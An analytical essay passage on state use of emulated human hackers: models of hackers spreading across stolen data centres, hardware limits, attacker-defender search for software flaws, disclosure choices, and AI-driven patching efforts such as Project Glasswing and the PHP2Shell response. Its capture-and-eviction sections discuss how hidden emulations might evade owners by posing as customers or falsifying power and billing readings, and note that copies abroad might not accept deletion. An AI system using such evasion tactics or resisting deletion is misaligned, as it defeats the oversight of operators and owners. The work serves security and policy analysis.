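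Shulman suggested several ways to get the hardware. A government could hand over much of the computing capacity in its country's server farms. A private firm could sell music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, or make secret deals with billionaires. The firm could keep the emulations on its own computers, where they would be safer from theft.

Hanson objected that a profitable product gives its maker wealth but no special ability to find more, and that anyone else with money can pay for research. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its researchers at cost while everyone else pays the market price. Hanson replied that the real cost of using an emulation is what someone else would have paid for it. If an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and would rent for $150, a project that keeps the engineer for itself gives up $150 an hour.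 He added that if firms gained much by supplying themselves, they would combine into large groups, but such groups usually become more efficient when they break up. Another participant, James Miller, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

Shulman answered that the leader would not sell the technology early, because selling it would give away the secret. As long as only the leader knew how to make cheap emulations, its research money would buy much more progress than anyone else's. Loans depend on lenders expecting to be repaid and on governments leaving the firm alone. Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave the firm alone.

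Hanson's argument about cost is strongest once emulated workers are for sale. Before then, rivals cannot hire any, and the leader keeps its advantage for as long as it keeps the secret. Both sides also mostly assume that people pay for the computers they use. A hacker can steal computing time instead, so even a project with no money could grow.

### A model of capture and eviction

A simple model shows when such growth would continue. Let *n* be the number of emulated hackers running on stolen computers. On average, each captures enough hardware for *g* more hackers a day, and the owners evict a fraction *d* of them a day. Then

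d*n*/d*t* = (*g* − *d*)*n*,

until *n* reaches a ceiling *K*, the number of hackers that all the suitable computers within reach can hold. Below the ceiling, *n* doubles every ln 2 / (*g* − *d*) days. With *g* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1 that is about 3.5 days, and one hacker becomes about 400 in a month.

These rates are purely illustrative. The next table keeps *g* at 0.3 and varies how quickly the owners react.

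| Fraction evicted per day (*d*) | Average stay on a computer | New hackers hosted per stay (*g*/*d*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 days | 3 | Doubles every 3.5 days |
| 0.2 | 5 days | 1.5 | Doubles every 7 days |
| 0.3 | 3.3 days | 1 | Stays the same |
| 0.6 | 1.7 days | 0.5 | Halves every 2.3 days |

The third column works like the reproduction number of a disease. The hackers multiply if each one makes room for more than one other before it is evicted, and die out if each makes room for fewer than one. If owners evicted intruders after an average of one hour, *d* would be 24, and each hacker would have to capture a new host every hour to keep their number steady.

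The hackers die out only if all of them depend on stolen machines. Suppose the state also has *m* hackers at home, where nobody can evict them, and these capture computers at the same rate. When *d* is greater than *g*, the number on stolen computers settles at

*n* = *g* × *m* / (*d* − *g*).

With 100 hackers at home, *g* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.4, there would be 300 more abroad. So even if owners evict intruders faster than the intruders spread, they may have to keep evicting them indefinitely unless they can stop the source.

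*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses an equation of the same form for AI agents, but without a ceiling. In this model, an attempt to add agents succeeds with probability *q*, and success adds κ agents for each one that tried. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, so it grows only if *q* exceeds μ/κ. For example, if each success adds two agents and the losses are 10%, the agents must succeed more than 5% of the time for the population to grow.

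Their main result is that when larger groups of cooperating agents succeed more often, a small group may shrink while a large group of exactly the same agents grows. Suppose that, with the same losses, ten hackers succeed in 4% of their joint attempts and a thousand succeed in 15%. The ten will gradually disappear, while the thousand will multiply. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

A defender who had tested a few emulated hackers and seen them fail to spread could be wrong about a large force of them. A state could also start above the threshold by sending out a large team. But large numbers of intruders may be easier to notice. Crawley and Tanaka keep the loss rate constant for simplicity. They offer their model as a framework for discussion and don't claim that its predictions are precise.

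### Which computers could host an emulation

The ceiling *K* could be very low. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a running emulation would need 3 to 5 petabytes of memory for the state of its synapses, the connections between neurons. It also estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. These are rough calculations made partly with an AI model's help. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them. Estimates below 37,500 chips therefore require some way to store the synapses more compactly.

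The table uses the uncompressed figures. Zanichelli and colleagues give the sizes of El Capitan, an American supercomputer, and Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI. LineShine is a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

| Computer | Memory (petabytes) | Emulations it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Home computer with 16 gigabytes | 0.000016 | None |
| El Capitan | 5.4 | 1 |
| Colossus, with its first 100,000 H100 chips | 8 | 1 or 2 |
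| LineShine, including its slower memory | 13 | 2 to 4 |

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has already used LineShine to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes (its separate computers), but needed only 4,608 to fit in memory. Those 4,608 nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, close to the lower estimate for an emulation.

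The simulation did not model a particular person. Its synapses followed statistical patterns from brain scans and could not change, so it could not learn. Because the programmers generate the connections at random from a formula, the computer can recreate them when it needs them instead of keeping them in memory. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Recreating connections this way would not work for an emulated hacker, because no short formula can reproduce synapses that hold what a person has learned.

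A thief could fit one three-petabyte mind on about 190,000 home computers with 16 gigabytes each, but delays between the computers would slow it down. A typical simulation updates every neuron every tenth of a millisecond, and the computers have to exchange signals as they go. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, each process sent signals to about 19,000 others on average. If home computers took 20 milliseconds to exchange signals over the internet and had to wait for them at every step, the emulation would run at a two-hundredth of human speed. Some signals in the brain take several steps to arrive, so a clever program could hide part of the delay. The emulation would also lose part of the mind whenever someone switched off one of the computers.

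Even good connections limit how fast an emulation can run. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model of 86 billion simplified neurons that took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity on 14,012 graphics chips. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that better software could run an emulation at up to about five times human speed on the chips of the mid-2020s. At a thousand times human speed, each step of the simulation would last a tenth of a microsecond, and LineShine needs about ten times as long to send a signal from one node to the next. So captured data centres of this kind could give a state more hackers, but not the thousandfold speed-up used in earlier examples.

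Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware and do most of their work only when a neuron fires, might change this. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention is Intel's Hala Point, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 of them. But a thief can only steal computers that already exist, and few owners would have a reason to build that many before emulation was possible.

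The world's AI chips could have run few emulations in the mid-2020s. A forecast in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the stock at the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, those stocks could run 900, 2,000 and 5,000 emulations. If thieves captured 1% of the stock at the end of 2026, *K* would be 20. With the growth rates from the first example, one emulated hacker would multiply to that ceiling in 15 days and then stop.

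By the time anyone can emulate a human, *K* may be much higher. Zanichelli and colleagues report that El Capitan has 540 times as much memory as the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004. Another increase of that size would let one machine hold roughly 600 to 1,000 emulations. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold over the same period, but connections between chips have improved more slowly than memory, so future machines might hold many minds well before they can run them very fast.

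### How an owner would notice

At 20,000 chips per emulation, each hacker would have to capture 6,000 chips a day to reach the rate *g* = 0.3. The chips have to be close together and well connected, so the hacker would need to capture large data centres and supercomputers rather than a few chips at a time from offices around the world. These machines are expensive, and the companies or governments that own them have good reason to watch them.

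An intruder would also find it hard to hide the work. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s use 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. Operators would see a sudden rise in power use if the chips had been idle, and customers would complain that their jobs had stopped if the chips had been busy. The theft would cost the owner about $40,000 an hour in lost rental income at 2026 prices, or almost a million dollars a day.

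Copying the mind to a captured site would attract attention as well. At *g* = 0.3, each hacker would have to send out 3 to 5 petabytes every three and a third days, which would take 83 to 139 gigabits per second continuously. The state could send the data from home instead, but the captured site would still have to receive it. A hidden emulation might avoid these problems by posing as a legitimate customer with a large contract, especially if the hackers could falsify the bills and the power readings, as Stuxnet falsified readings at Natanz.

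If several emulations shared one data centre, its operators could also remove all of them at once. The model's steady daily losses would then be misleading, because the number of hackers might grow for weeks and then collapse within hours. The state could keep saved copies of the hackers at home, but would lose the stolen hardware and anything the hackers had learned since they last reported back.

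### What a state with its own data centres would gain

A state that leads in emulation must already have at least one computer able to run a mind, and probably many. If it controlled a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026, it could run 200 emulations, and capturing a cluster of 100,000 more chips would add five. The state could more safely requisition computers from its own companies, as Shulman suggested, or rent them through a front company abroad. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the price of running one emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At $40,000 an hour, running one for a year would cost about $350 million, which a great power could afford for a hacker it badly wanted.

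Even a state that captured a data centre might do better to run AI models on it than an emulation. The same source estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Unless the emulated person could do something those models could not, the attacker would get more hacking done with the models, which it could also move in and out of the data centre much faster.

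If a rival found an emulation running on one of its computers, it could save a copy of the emulation's memory before switching it off, and so capture one of the state's hackers. The state would also lose the close supervision that Shulman's loyal superorganisms depend on, because nobody at home could be sure that a copy abroad had accepted deletion on time.

Theft makes more sense for a state or group with few computers. If a follower had stolen an emulation but had no machine to run it on, capturing one large data centre for a few weeks would at least let it test whether the mind worked. The leader might still attack the same data centres to stop its rivals from using them, but it would only need to switch them off.

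The leader could also use stolen computers that are too small to run an emulation. An office computer can test exploits or disguise where an attack comes from. The emulations could stay on the state's own hardware while thousands of ordinary machines did this work for them. Losing one of those machines would do the state little harm, and its owner would be much less likely than the owner of a larger computer to notice the extra electricity use.

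## A model of attackers and defenders searching for the same flaws

An attacker can use a flaw as a zero-day only while the defenders don't know about it. A state that sets thousands of emulated hackers to search a program may therefore gain little if the program's defenders have already found most of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a simple model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* to work out who benefits when both sides search harder.

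### The formula and its assumptions

Let *N* be the number of flaws in the software, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defenders' effort, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed *N*. The second is the share of all flaws that the defenders miss. If a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds 20 while the defenders find 30, the defenders miss an average of 70% of the attacker's 20, which leaves 14 zero-days.

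Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until it has found them all.

The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defenders miss | Expected zero-days |
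|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When the two sides have searched little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more effort by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defenders have found half the flaws, more effort by both leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

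Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall twice as long may be far more than twice as useful. France had not extended its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. They think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

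The model also limits Rescorla's argument that defenders gain little by looking for flaws because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. The argument holds when defenders search little, since finding one flaw in 100 removes only about 1% of the attacker's stock of flaws, but it weakens as they find more.

### What a tenfold lead is worth

A state that leads in emulation would be able to put much more effort into the search than its rivals. In the next table, the attacker always puts in ten times as much effort as the defenders.

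| Attacker's effort | Defenders' effort | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | 90 | 10 |

In every row the attacker finds all 100 flaws, so adding more hackers makes no difference, and the number of zero-days depends only on how many flaws the defenders have found. If they have found 50, the attacker gets 50 zero-days whether its effort is 100 or 50,000. So a rival could protect itself without matching the leader's number of hackers, as long as it could find most of its own flaws.

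The rival would also have help, because *D* includes the effort of everyone who wants the flaws fixed, such as the manufacturer, security firms and researchers in other countries. If the leader's effort is 100, the rival's is 10 and the other defenders' is 40, the leader has a tenfold lead over the rival but only a twofold lead over the defenders as a whole. It gets 50 zero-days instead of the 90 it would get against the rival alone. The rival would lack most of this help with a program that only it uses.

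### Harder searches and overlapping discoveries

Flaws usually get harder to find as a search goes on. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for this in an appendix and find that the basic pattern survives, but the defenders may need far more effort to benefit from it. For example, suppose each unit of effort turns up one flaw at random, which may be one that the same side already knows. The expected number of zero-days is then roughly

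*N* × (1 − e<sup>−*A*/*N*</sup>) × e<sup>−*D*/*N*</sup>.

| Attacker's effort | Defenders' effort | Zero-days in the original model | Zero-days with repeated finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 57 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 900 | 90 | 10 | 41 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0 | 5 |

The defenders now need an effort of about 460, up from 99 in the original model, to leave such an attacker with a single zero-day.

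Attackers and defenders may also find more of the same flaws than chance would predict, especially if they use similar tools. In the appendix's model, this favours the defenders. If each side independently finds 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 25 zero-days. If the defenders' 50 include 40 of the attacker's, the attacker has only ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might increase the overlap, and the duplicate reports about the Linux kernel in 2026 are consistent with this.

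But overlap doesn't protect against an attacker who finds every flaw. If the attacker knows all 100 flaws and the defenders know 50, the attacker has 50 zero-days no matter how similar the two sides' methods are.

### New code brings new flaws

Programmers keep adding flaws while attackers and defenders search for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

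Old flaws can matter more than new ones for a long time. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. About 62% of the reported vulnerabilities predated the study period. Most of the defenders' work was therefore on a fixed stock of flaws, much as the model assumes.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove how long it could take to clear such a stock. They write about attacks on AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any list of flaws. Suppose that in each round of testing the defenders have at least a probability *ε* of finding any given flaw that remains. If every fix works and no later update undoes it, they will eventually fix all *N* flaws. The probability that they have finished is at least 1 − *δ* after

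ln(*N*/*δ*) / *ε*

rounds. With 100 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each one in any week, 185 weeks are enough for 99% confidence. If the list keeps growing, the defenders may fix every particular flaw sooner or later and still never reach a day when none is left.

A small extension of the model shows what this does to a tenfold lead. Let programmers add *v* flaws a month. For each flaw, let *a* be the monthly rate at which the attacker finds it, *d* the rate at which the defenders find and fix it, and *r* the rate at which programmers replace the code containing it. The average number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

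*v* × *a* / [(*a* + *d* + *r*) × (*d* + *r*)].

The table assumes ten new flaws a month and code that stays in use for 50 months on average.

| Defenders' average time to find a flaw | Attacker's average time | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 months | 100 months | 154 |
| 100 months | 10 months | 256 |
| 10 months | 1 month | 74 |
| 1 month | 3 days | 9 |

More effort on both sides still helps the attacker first and the defenders later, but the attacker always has something left.

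### Waiting for fixes

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defenders find it. In practice, someone still has to write a patch and install it, which is why *Game Theory*, from the security company ForAllSecure, calls disclosure only a precursor to defence.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the flaws that defenders have found as a queue. If flaws join the queue at a rate *γ* and engineers can fix them at a rate *μ*, the average time from finding a flaw to fixing it is 1/(*μ* − *γ*). For a team that can fix ten flaws a week, that time is half a week if eight arrive each week, and ten weeks if 9.9 arrive. A rival that suddenly found thousands of old flaws with its own emulations or AI agents might therefore take a long time to fix them. The paper shows that defenders with a fixed budget do best when they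 find flaws at a rate equal to their spare capacity for fixing them, *μ* − *γ*.

They also give an example in which doubling both sides' capabilities leaves the defenders much worse off. Each flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, while others use the flaw and leave. Before the doubling, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, the defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25, and their spare capacity for fixing them is 0.20. Attackers exploit an average flaw 34 times before the defenders fix it. After the doubling, the attackers' growth rate is 0.55, which exceeds the defenders' discovery rate of 0.50. The expected number of exploits becomes infinite, because a few flaws that go unnoticed for a long time attract enormous numbers of attackers. With these figures, doubling everything again would not help the defenders.

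This contradicts the prediction that enough effort on both sides eventually favours defence. But the example depends on attackers drawing in others without limit, which fits many criminals exploiting a well-known flaw better than a state keeping one secret. A state could run only as many emulated hackers as its hardware allowed. In a second version of the model, where interest in a flaw fades with time, the number of exploits stays finite.

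Faster repair also helps more against some attacks than others. Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples show that it can shorten a break-in without making it less likely. That would help a power company get its machines running again, but a patch that arrives a week later wouldn't stop a spy who needs one night to copy a research archive.

Defenders may also be slower to adopt tools that would raise their effort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which makes the tools hard to adopt in critical sectors. Attackers don't need that assurance, because an emulated hacker whose exploit crashes the target has lost an opportunity, whereas a defender's faulty patch could stop a hospital's computers.

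### When one good flaw is enough

An attacker may need only one flaw to get into a single network. In the original model, an attacker needs an effort of *N*/(*N* − *D*) to expect one zero-day, provided the defenders have missed at least one. With 100 flaws, the required effort is 2 when the defenders have found 50, 10 when they have found 90, and 100 when they have found 99. A small human team could therefore break into poorly searched software almost as reliably as an army of emulations. The army would be most useful against software that defenders had searched thoroughly but not completely.

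Defenders who find almost all the flaws may still be vulnerable. If each side finds exactly 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker gets a zero-day unless both sides miss the same flaw, which happens one time in a hundred.

Flaws also differ in value. Perhaps only five of the 100 let an attacker take control of a machine. Defenders who have found 50 flaws at random will, on average, have missed two or three of those five, but they could do much better by starting with the code that strangers can reach over the internet. Both sides can set priorities this way, and the defenders know more about which of their machines matter.

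More generally, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that enough effort on both sides will favour defence if defenders can close any single route of attack almost completely and eventually have the resources to close them all. They doubt that a ship's defenders could ever close every route to incoming missiles. If 1% of missiles get past the interceptors, 100 missiles score one hit and 10,000 score 100, even if the defender also fires a hundred times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave deceptive messages, such as emails that trick staff into giving away passwords, for future work. These may behave more like missiles than like software flaws, because no patch makes a person impossible to fool. Emulated hackers who wrote such messages could keep gaining from larger numbers after they had run out of zero-days.

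### More than one round

The model covers a single contest, in which both sides spend all their effort at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that further rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not studied this in depth.

Timing could matter a lot to a state with a temporary lead. If its rival's defenders found 10 of 100 flaws in the first month and had found 90 after two years, the state's stock of zero-days would fall from 90 to 10. But it would keep any files it had copied in the first month, and perhaps some hidden programs that gave it access without the original flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave out the advantage of moving first, which scholars often treat as a separate question, but it may be one of the largest advantages for emulated hackers.

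Later rounds can also favour the victim. Defenders learn where to look from each attack they discover, and a government that has just lost its secrets will find it easier to fund a search for flaws.

### Reporting a flaw or keeping it secret

A state with emulated hackers would also have computers to protect. If it reports a flaw in software that both it and its rival use, the manufacturer can patch everyone's machines, including its rival's. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own machines remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* models this dilemma for a single organisation that both attacks and defends, as United States Cyber Command does.

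Suppose the leader finds all 100 flaws in a shared operating system, its rival finds ten, and everyone installs each patch immediately.

| What the leader does | What the rival does | Flaws the leader can use | Flaws the rival can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports all 100 | Reports its ten or keeps them | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps all 100 secret | Reports its ten | 90 | 0 |
| Keeps all 100 secret | Keeps its ten secret | 100 | 10 |
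| Secretly patches only its own machines | Keeps its ten secret | 100 | 0 |

Secrecy looks attractive to a leader that searches much better than its rival, because the rival will probably find few of the same flaws. Let *g* be the value of using a flaw against the rival, *h* the harm if the rival used it first, and *p* the chance that the rival finds it and uses it first. Keeping the flaw secret is better if *g* is greater than *p* × *h*. With *g* = 10 and *h* = 40, the leader should report the flaw only if *p* is above 25%. The harm could be very large for flaws that expose the leader's own emulation program to attack, so the leader might report those even if *p* were small.

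Reporting a flaw has another drawback, because people install patches late or never. An engineer can often find the flaw by comparing the old version of a program with the new one, and then attack the machines that still run the old one. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) cites research showing that attackers lead before a patch comes out, defenders gain ground just after it, and attackers regain the lead once the first rush to install it is over. A sudden flood of excellent bug reports could also reveal that the state had emulated hackers.

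The fourth row of the table looks best for the leader, but it would be hard to keep such patches secret on millions of civilian machines. It would be easier on a few isolated networks, but that would leave the leader's banks and power stations exposed. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, makes this objection to stockpiling in general and argues that states should concentrate on defence, which would maintain their attacking skills anyway because the two require similar knowledge.

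If the two states used entirely different software, the leader could patch everything of its own and keep every flaw it found in the rival's. Private software would also force the rival to steal a copy before searching it. But outsiders could no longer help with the defence. If the leader's own staff find 50 of 100 flaws and outsiders would have found another 40, a rival who steals a copy and finds ten flaws will have about five zero-days instead of one. Separate operating systems may also share chips or pieces of code, and the leader would still have to decide what to do about flaws in the shared parts.

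A large state would have to make such choices about thousands of flaws. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) calls strategy a bottleneck because people still plan it by hand, even when they have automated tools for finding, exploiting and patching flaws. Emulations could do this planning faster, but a government might hesitate to let them decide which hospitals to leave unprotected.

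### Whether cyberspace favours the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe show how the balance between attack and defence could change, but they don't say where it stands now. According to Lohn, scholars appear to lean towards thinking cyberspace favours attack but have reached no consensus.

Healey argues that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades. The internet's designers put availability ahead of security, and it has become too complex for anyone to understand fully. Many organisations also use the same software, so an attacker can spread the cost of one exploit over thousands of victims. A single intrusion at the software company SolarWinds directly affected 18,000 companies. Healey also cites simulations in which failures became far more likely to spread between machines once 43% of the machines shared the same exploitable flaw. Emulated hackers would suit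 attacks on widely shared flaws, because even a very expensive search could be worthwhile if one flaw gave access to a whole country's computers.

Slayton thinks a balance between attack and defence can be assessed only for particular opponents with particular goals. Skilled organisations can attack or defend complicated systems more cheaply. Attackers often seem to have the advantage because they choose simple goals, such as copying files, and because many defenders manage their systems badly. Damaging machinery is harder. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, estimates that Stuxnet cost its makers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. She puts the delay to Iran's nuclear program at less than three months, far below the American officials' estimate. But both sides valued the program at around $10 billion a year, so cost probably did not decide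 what they did.

Stuxnet may be a poor guide to other operations. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, called it a likely outlier, and Healey compares relying on it to studying the world's car industry through Rolls-Royce. Slayton replies that it deserves study because many states would like to do the same thing. That is a fair reason to study Stuxnet, but it doesn't establish how much we can learn from it about cheaper attacks on many victims at once.

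Healey also objects that scholars who compare pairs of states miss most incidents. One of their most complete collections has 267 incidents from a decade, while a leading industry database lists nearly 30,000 confirmed incidents from a single year. Slayton would probably reply that many thefts from badly run companies are weak evidence about a contest between two capable governments.

The trend may have started to favour defenders before the AI-assisted attacks of 2026. Healey and Jain (2025) report in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* that organisations took more than 400 days to detect and remove an intruder in 2011, but about 12 days by 2025. The share of tested applications without any of the ten most critical kinds of web security flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025. Yet companies were reporting 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008, and the median loss had risen fifteenfold.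 The largest companies had become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small ones had become twice as likely.

That split supports Slayton's emphasis on organisation, since large and small companies face many of the same attackers and use much of the same software. It also makes *D* hard to estimate for a whole country. The manufacturer may have found a flaw years ago, but a small supplier that never installed the patch is as exposed as if nobody had found it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's ideas to organisations like this, which are slow to adopt new defences.

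Measuring *A* is no easier. Slayton notes that intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, and an organiser of the US National Security Agency's defence exercises said that the agency did not count them. A state with emulated hackers could measure its own effort precisely, but it would have to guess how much its rival had already found and fixed.

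## Automated defense in practice: finding, fixing and replacing weak software

AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than patching them. By late 2026 defenders had long lists of known flaws they had not fixed, and a rival facing emulated hackers would have to fix the flaws on its own list before the hackers found them.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a program that runs a company's website. The people who maintain the program first have to reproduce the problem, because many reports are wrong. They then find the cause, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else. After they release it, the company's staff test the new version and pick a time to install it, since they may have to take the website offline.

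| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the report | Reproducing the flaw, grouping duplicates | A maintainer's decision on whether it matters |
| Writing the patch | Drafting the change | Choosing between fixes that each break something |
| Testing | Writing and running tests | Checking other people's programs that depend on the code |
| Releasing | Very little | Warning large users without alerting attackers |
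| Installing | Finding the machines that need it | Approval, downtime and equipment that nobody can update |

Aspen Digital, part of an American think tank, has collected figures on how long it takes to fix software flaws. Companies took 112 days in 2017 to fix the most serious problems that hired testers found, and 37 days in 2024. The security company Veracode, which also counts less serious flaws, found that half of all flaws remain after 243 days. If flaws disappear at a constant rate, about 35% remain after a year and 12% after two. Attackers have also become quicker. The newly published flaws they exploited were 63 days old in 2018 and five days old in 2023.

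Some delays have nothing to do with programming. A power station may be able to update its control computers only during planned maintenance, and its oldest equipment may get no patches because the manufacturer no longer exists.

### Machines that write patches

In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

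The systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found and 61% of the 18 real ones. The real flaws are probably the better guide to ordinary software, though the sample is small. At $152 a task, a state could afford to find and repair flaws this way in every important program it uses. The models available in late 2026 are also much stronger than those used in the contest.

The contest ended once a system had submitted a patch that passed the organisers' checks, so nobody had to install the patch on a working hospital network. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's NCSC, thinks this installation step is why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. He opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political.

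An exploit either works or fails, so an automated tool can tell whether to try again. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal, and their changes can disrupt live systems. Martin reports that Chismon's examples include a patch that takes down a company's remote connections and a firewall rule that stops part of its business. Either might do as much damage as an attack, so Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. For now, he suggests giving AI low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging riskier jobs partly by how easily staff could undo what the AI did.

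Chismon's argument applies more to installing patches than to writing them, since programmers can test a patch privately many times before anyone relies on it. It also applies less to organisations that fix their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that companies patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a tool Anthropic had released for this purpose in the first three weeks after its release. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before. A state that employed the programmers of its most important software might work at a similar pace.

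### Early access to the strongest models

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 the company let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public. Within about a month they had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic also searched more than a thousand open-source projects, where fixes have come slowly.

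| Date and flaws counted | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, high or critical severity only | 6,202 | 530 | 75 |
| September 2026, all severities | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 202 or 421 |

The May figures come from Anthropic. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which counts the entries in Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity found 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard, and he suspects that nobody had checked the ledger carefully. The two rows count different kinds of flaw, so comparing them doesn't show whether fixing got faster or slower over the summer. But by either September figure, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in fifty of the flaws the models had flagged.

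Timing is part of the reason. By convention, maintainers get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and in May most of those periods had barely started. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But maintainers were overloaded too. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Schneier said in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws.

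A long list of unfixed flaws is dangerous if it is stolen. In September about 23,400 of the findings had not yet reached the public ledger. Many must be false alarms or trivial bugs, but an intruder who copied the full list would get a stock of zero-days without searching for them. Emulated hackers might therefore do better to break into places where others store reports of unfixed flaws, such as maintainers' private mailing lists, than to look for flaws in the code themselves.

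Early access has worked better where one authority controls the systems. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month in which nine British government organisations spent £13,000 in total, or about £1,400 each, using leading models to look for weaknesses in their own services. Staff fixed every critical weakness, and *When AI leaves the lab* reports no sign that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses found. An organisation without people to sort and fix the results might gain nothing. The NCSC has warned that a search can even make such an organisation's security worse, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

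### PHP2Shell

The hardest test of this system so far came in October 2026. PHP, a programming language used by some 70% of websites, had contained two serious flaws for more than a decade. Researchers named the flaws PHP2Shell.

If a request to a website reached PHP's memory limit while PHP was preparing data, PHP could leave the data half-prepared and later treat it as valid. On one common kind of server, an attacker could use this to run code without a password. The other flaw meant that, after a fatal error, PHP could keep using memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

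A developer saw signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024, while fixing a different problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that nobody knew how to exploit the flaw and that every proposed fix had a drawback. One might break existing websites, another might let attackers crash servers, and another needed changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and started for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

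AI-assisted research ended the argument. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July as part of an OpenAI program to secure open-source software, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. The fix then became the foundation's top priority, and by the end people were working on it around the clock. Even so, the patches did not come out until 71 days after Calif's report.

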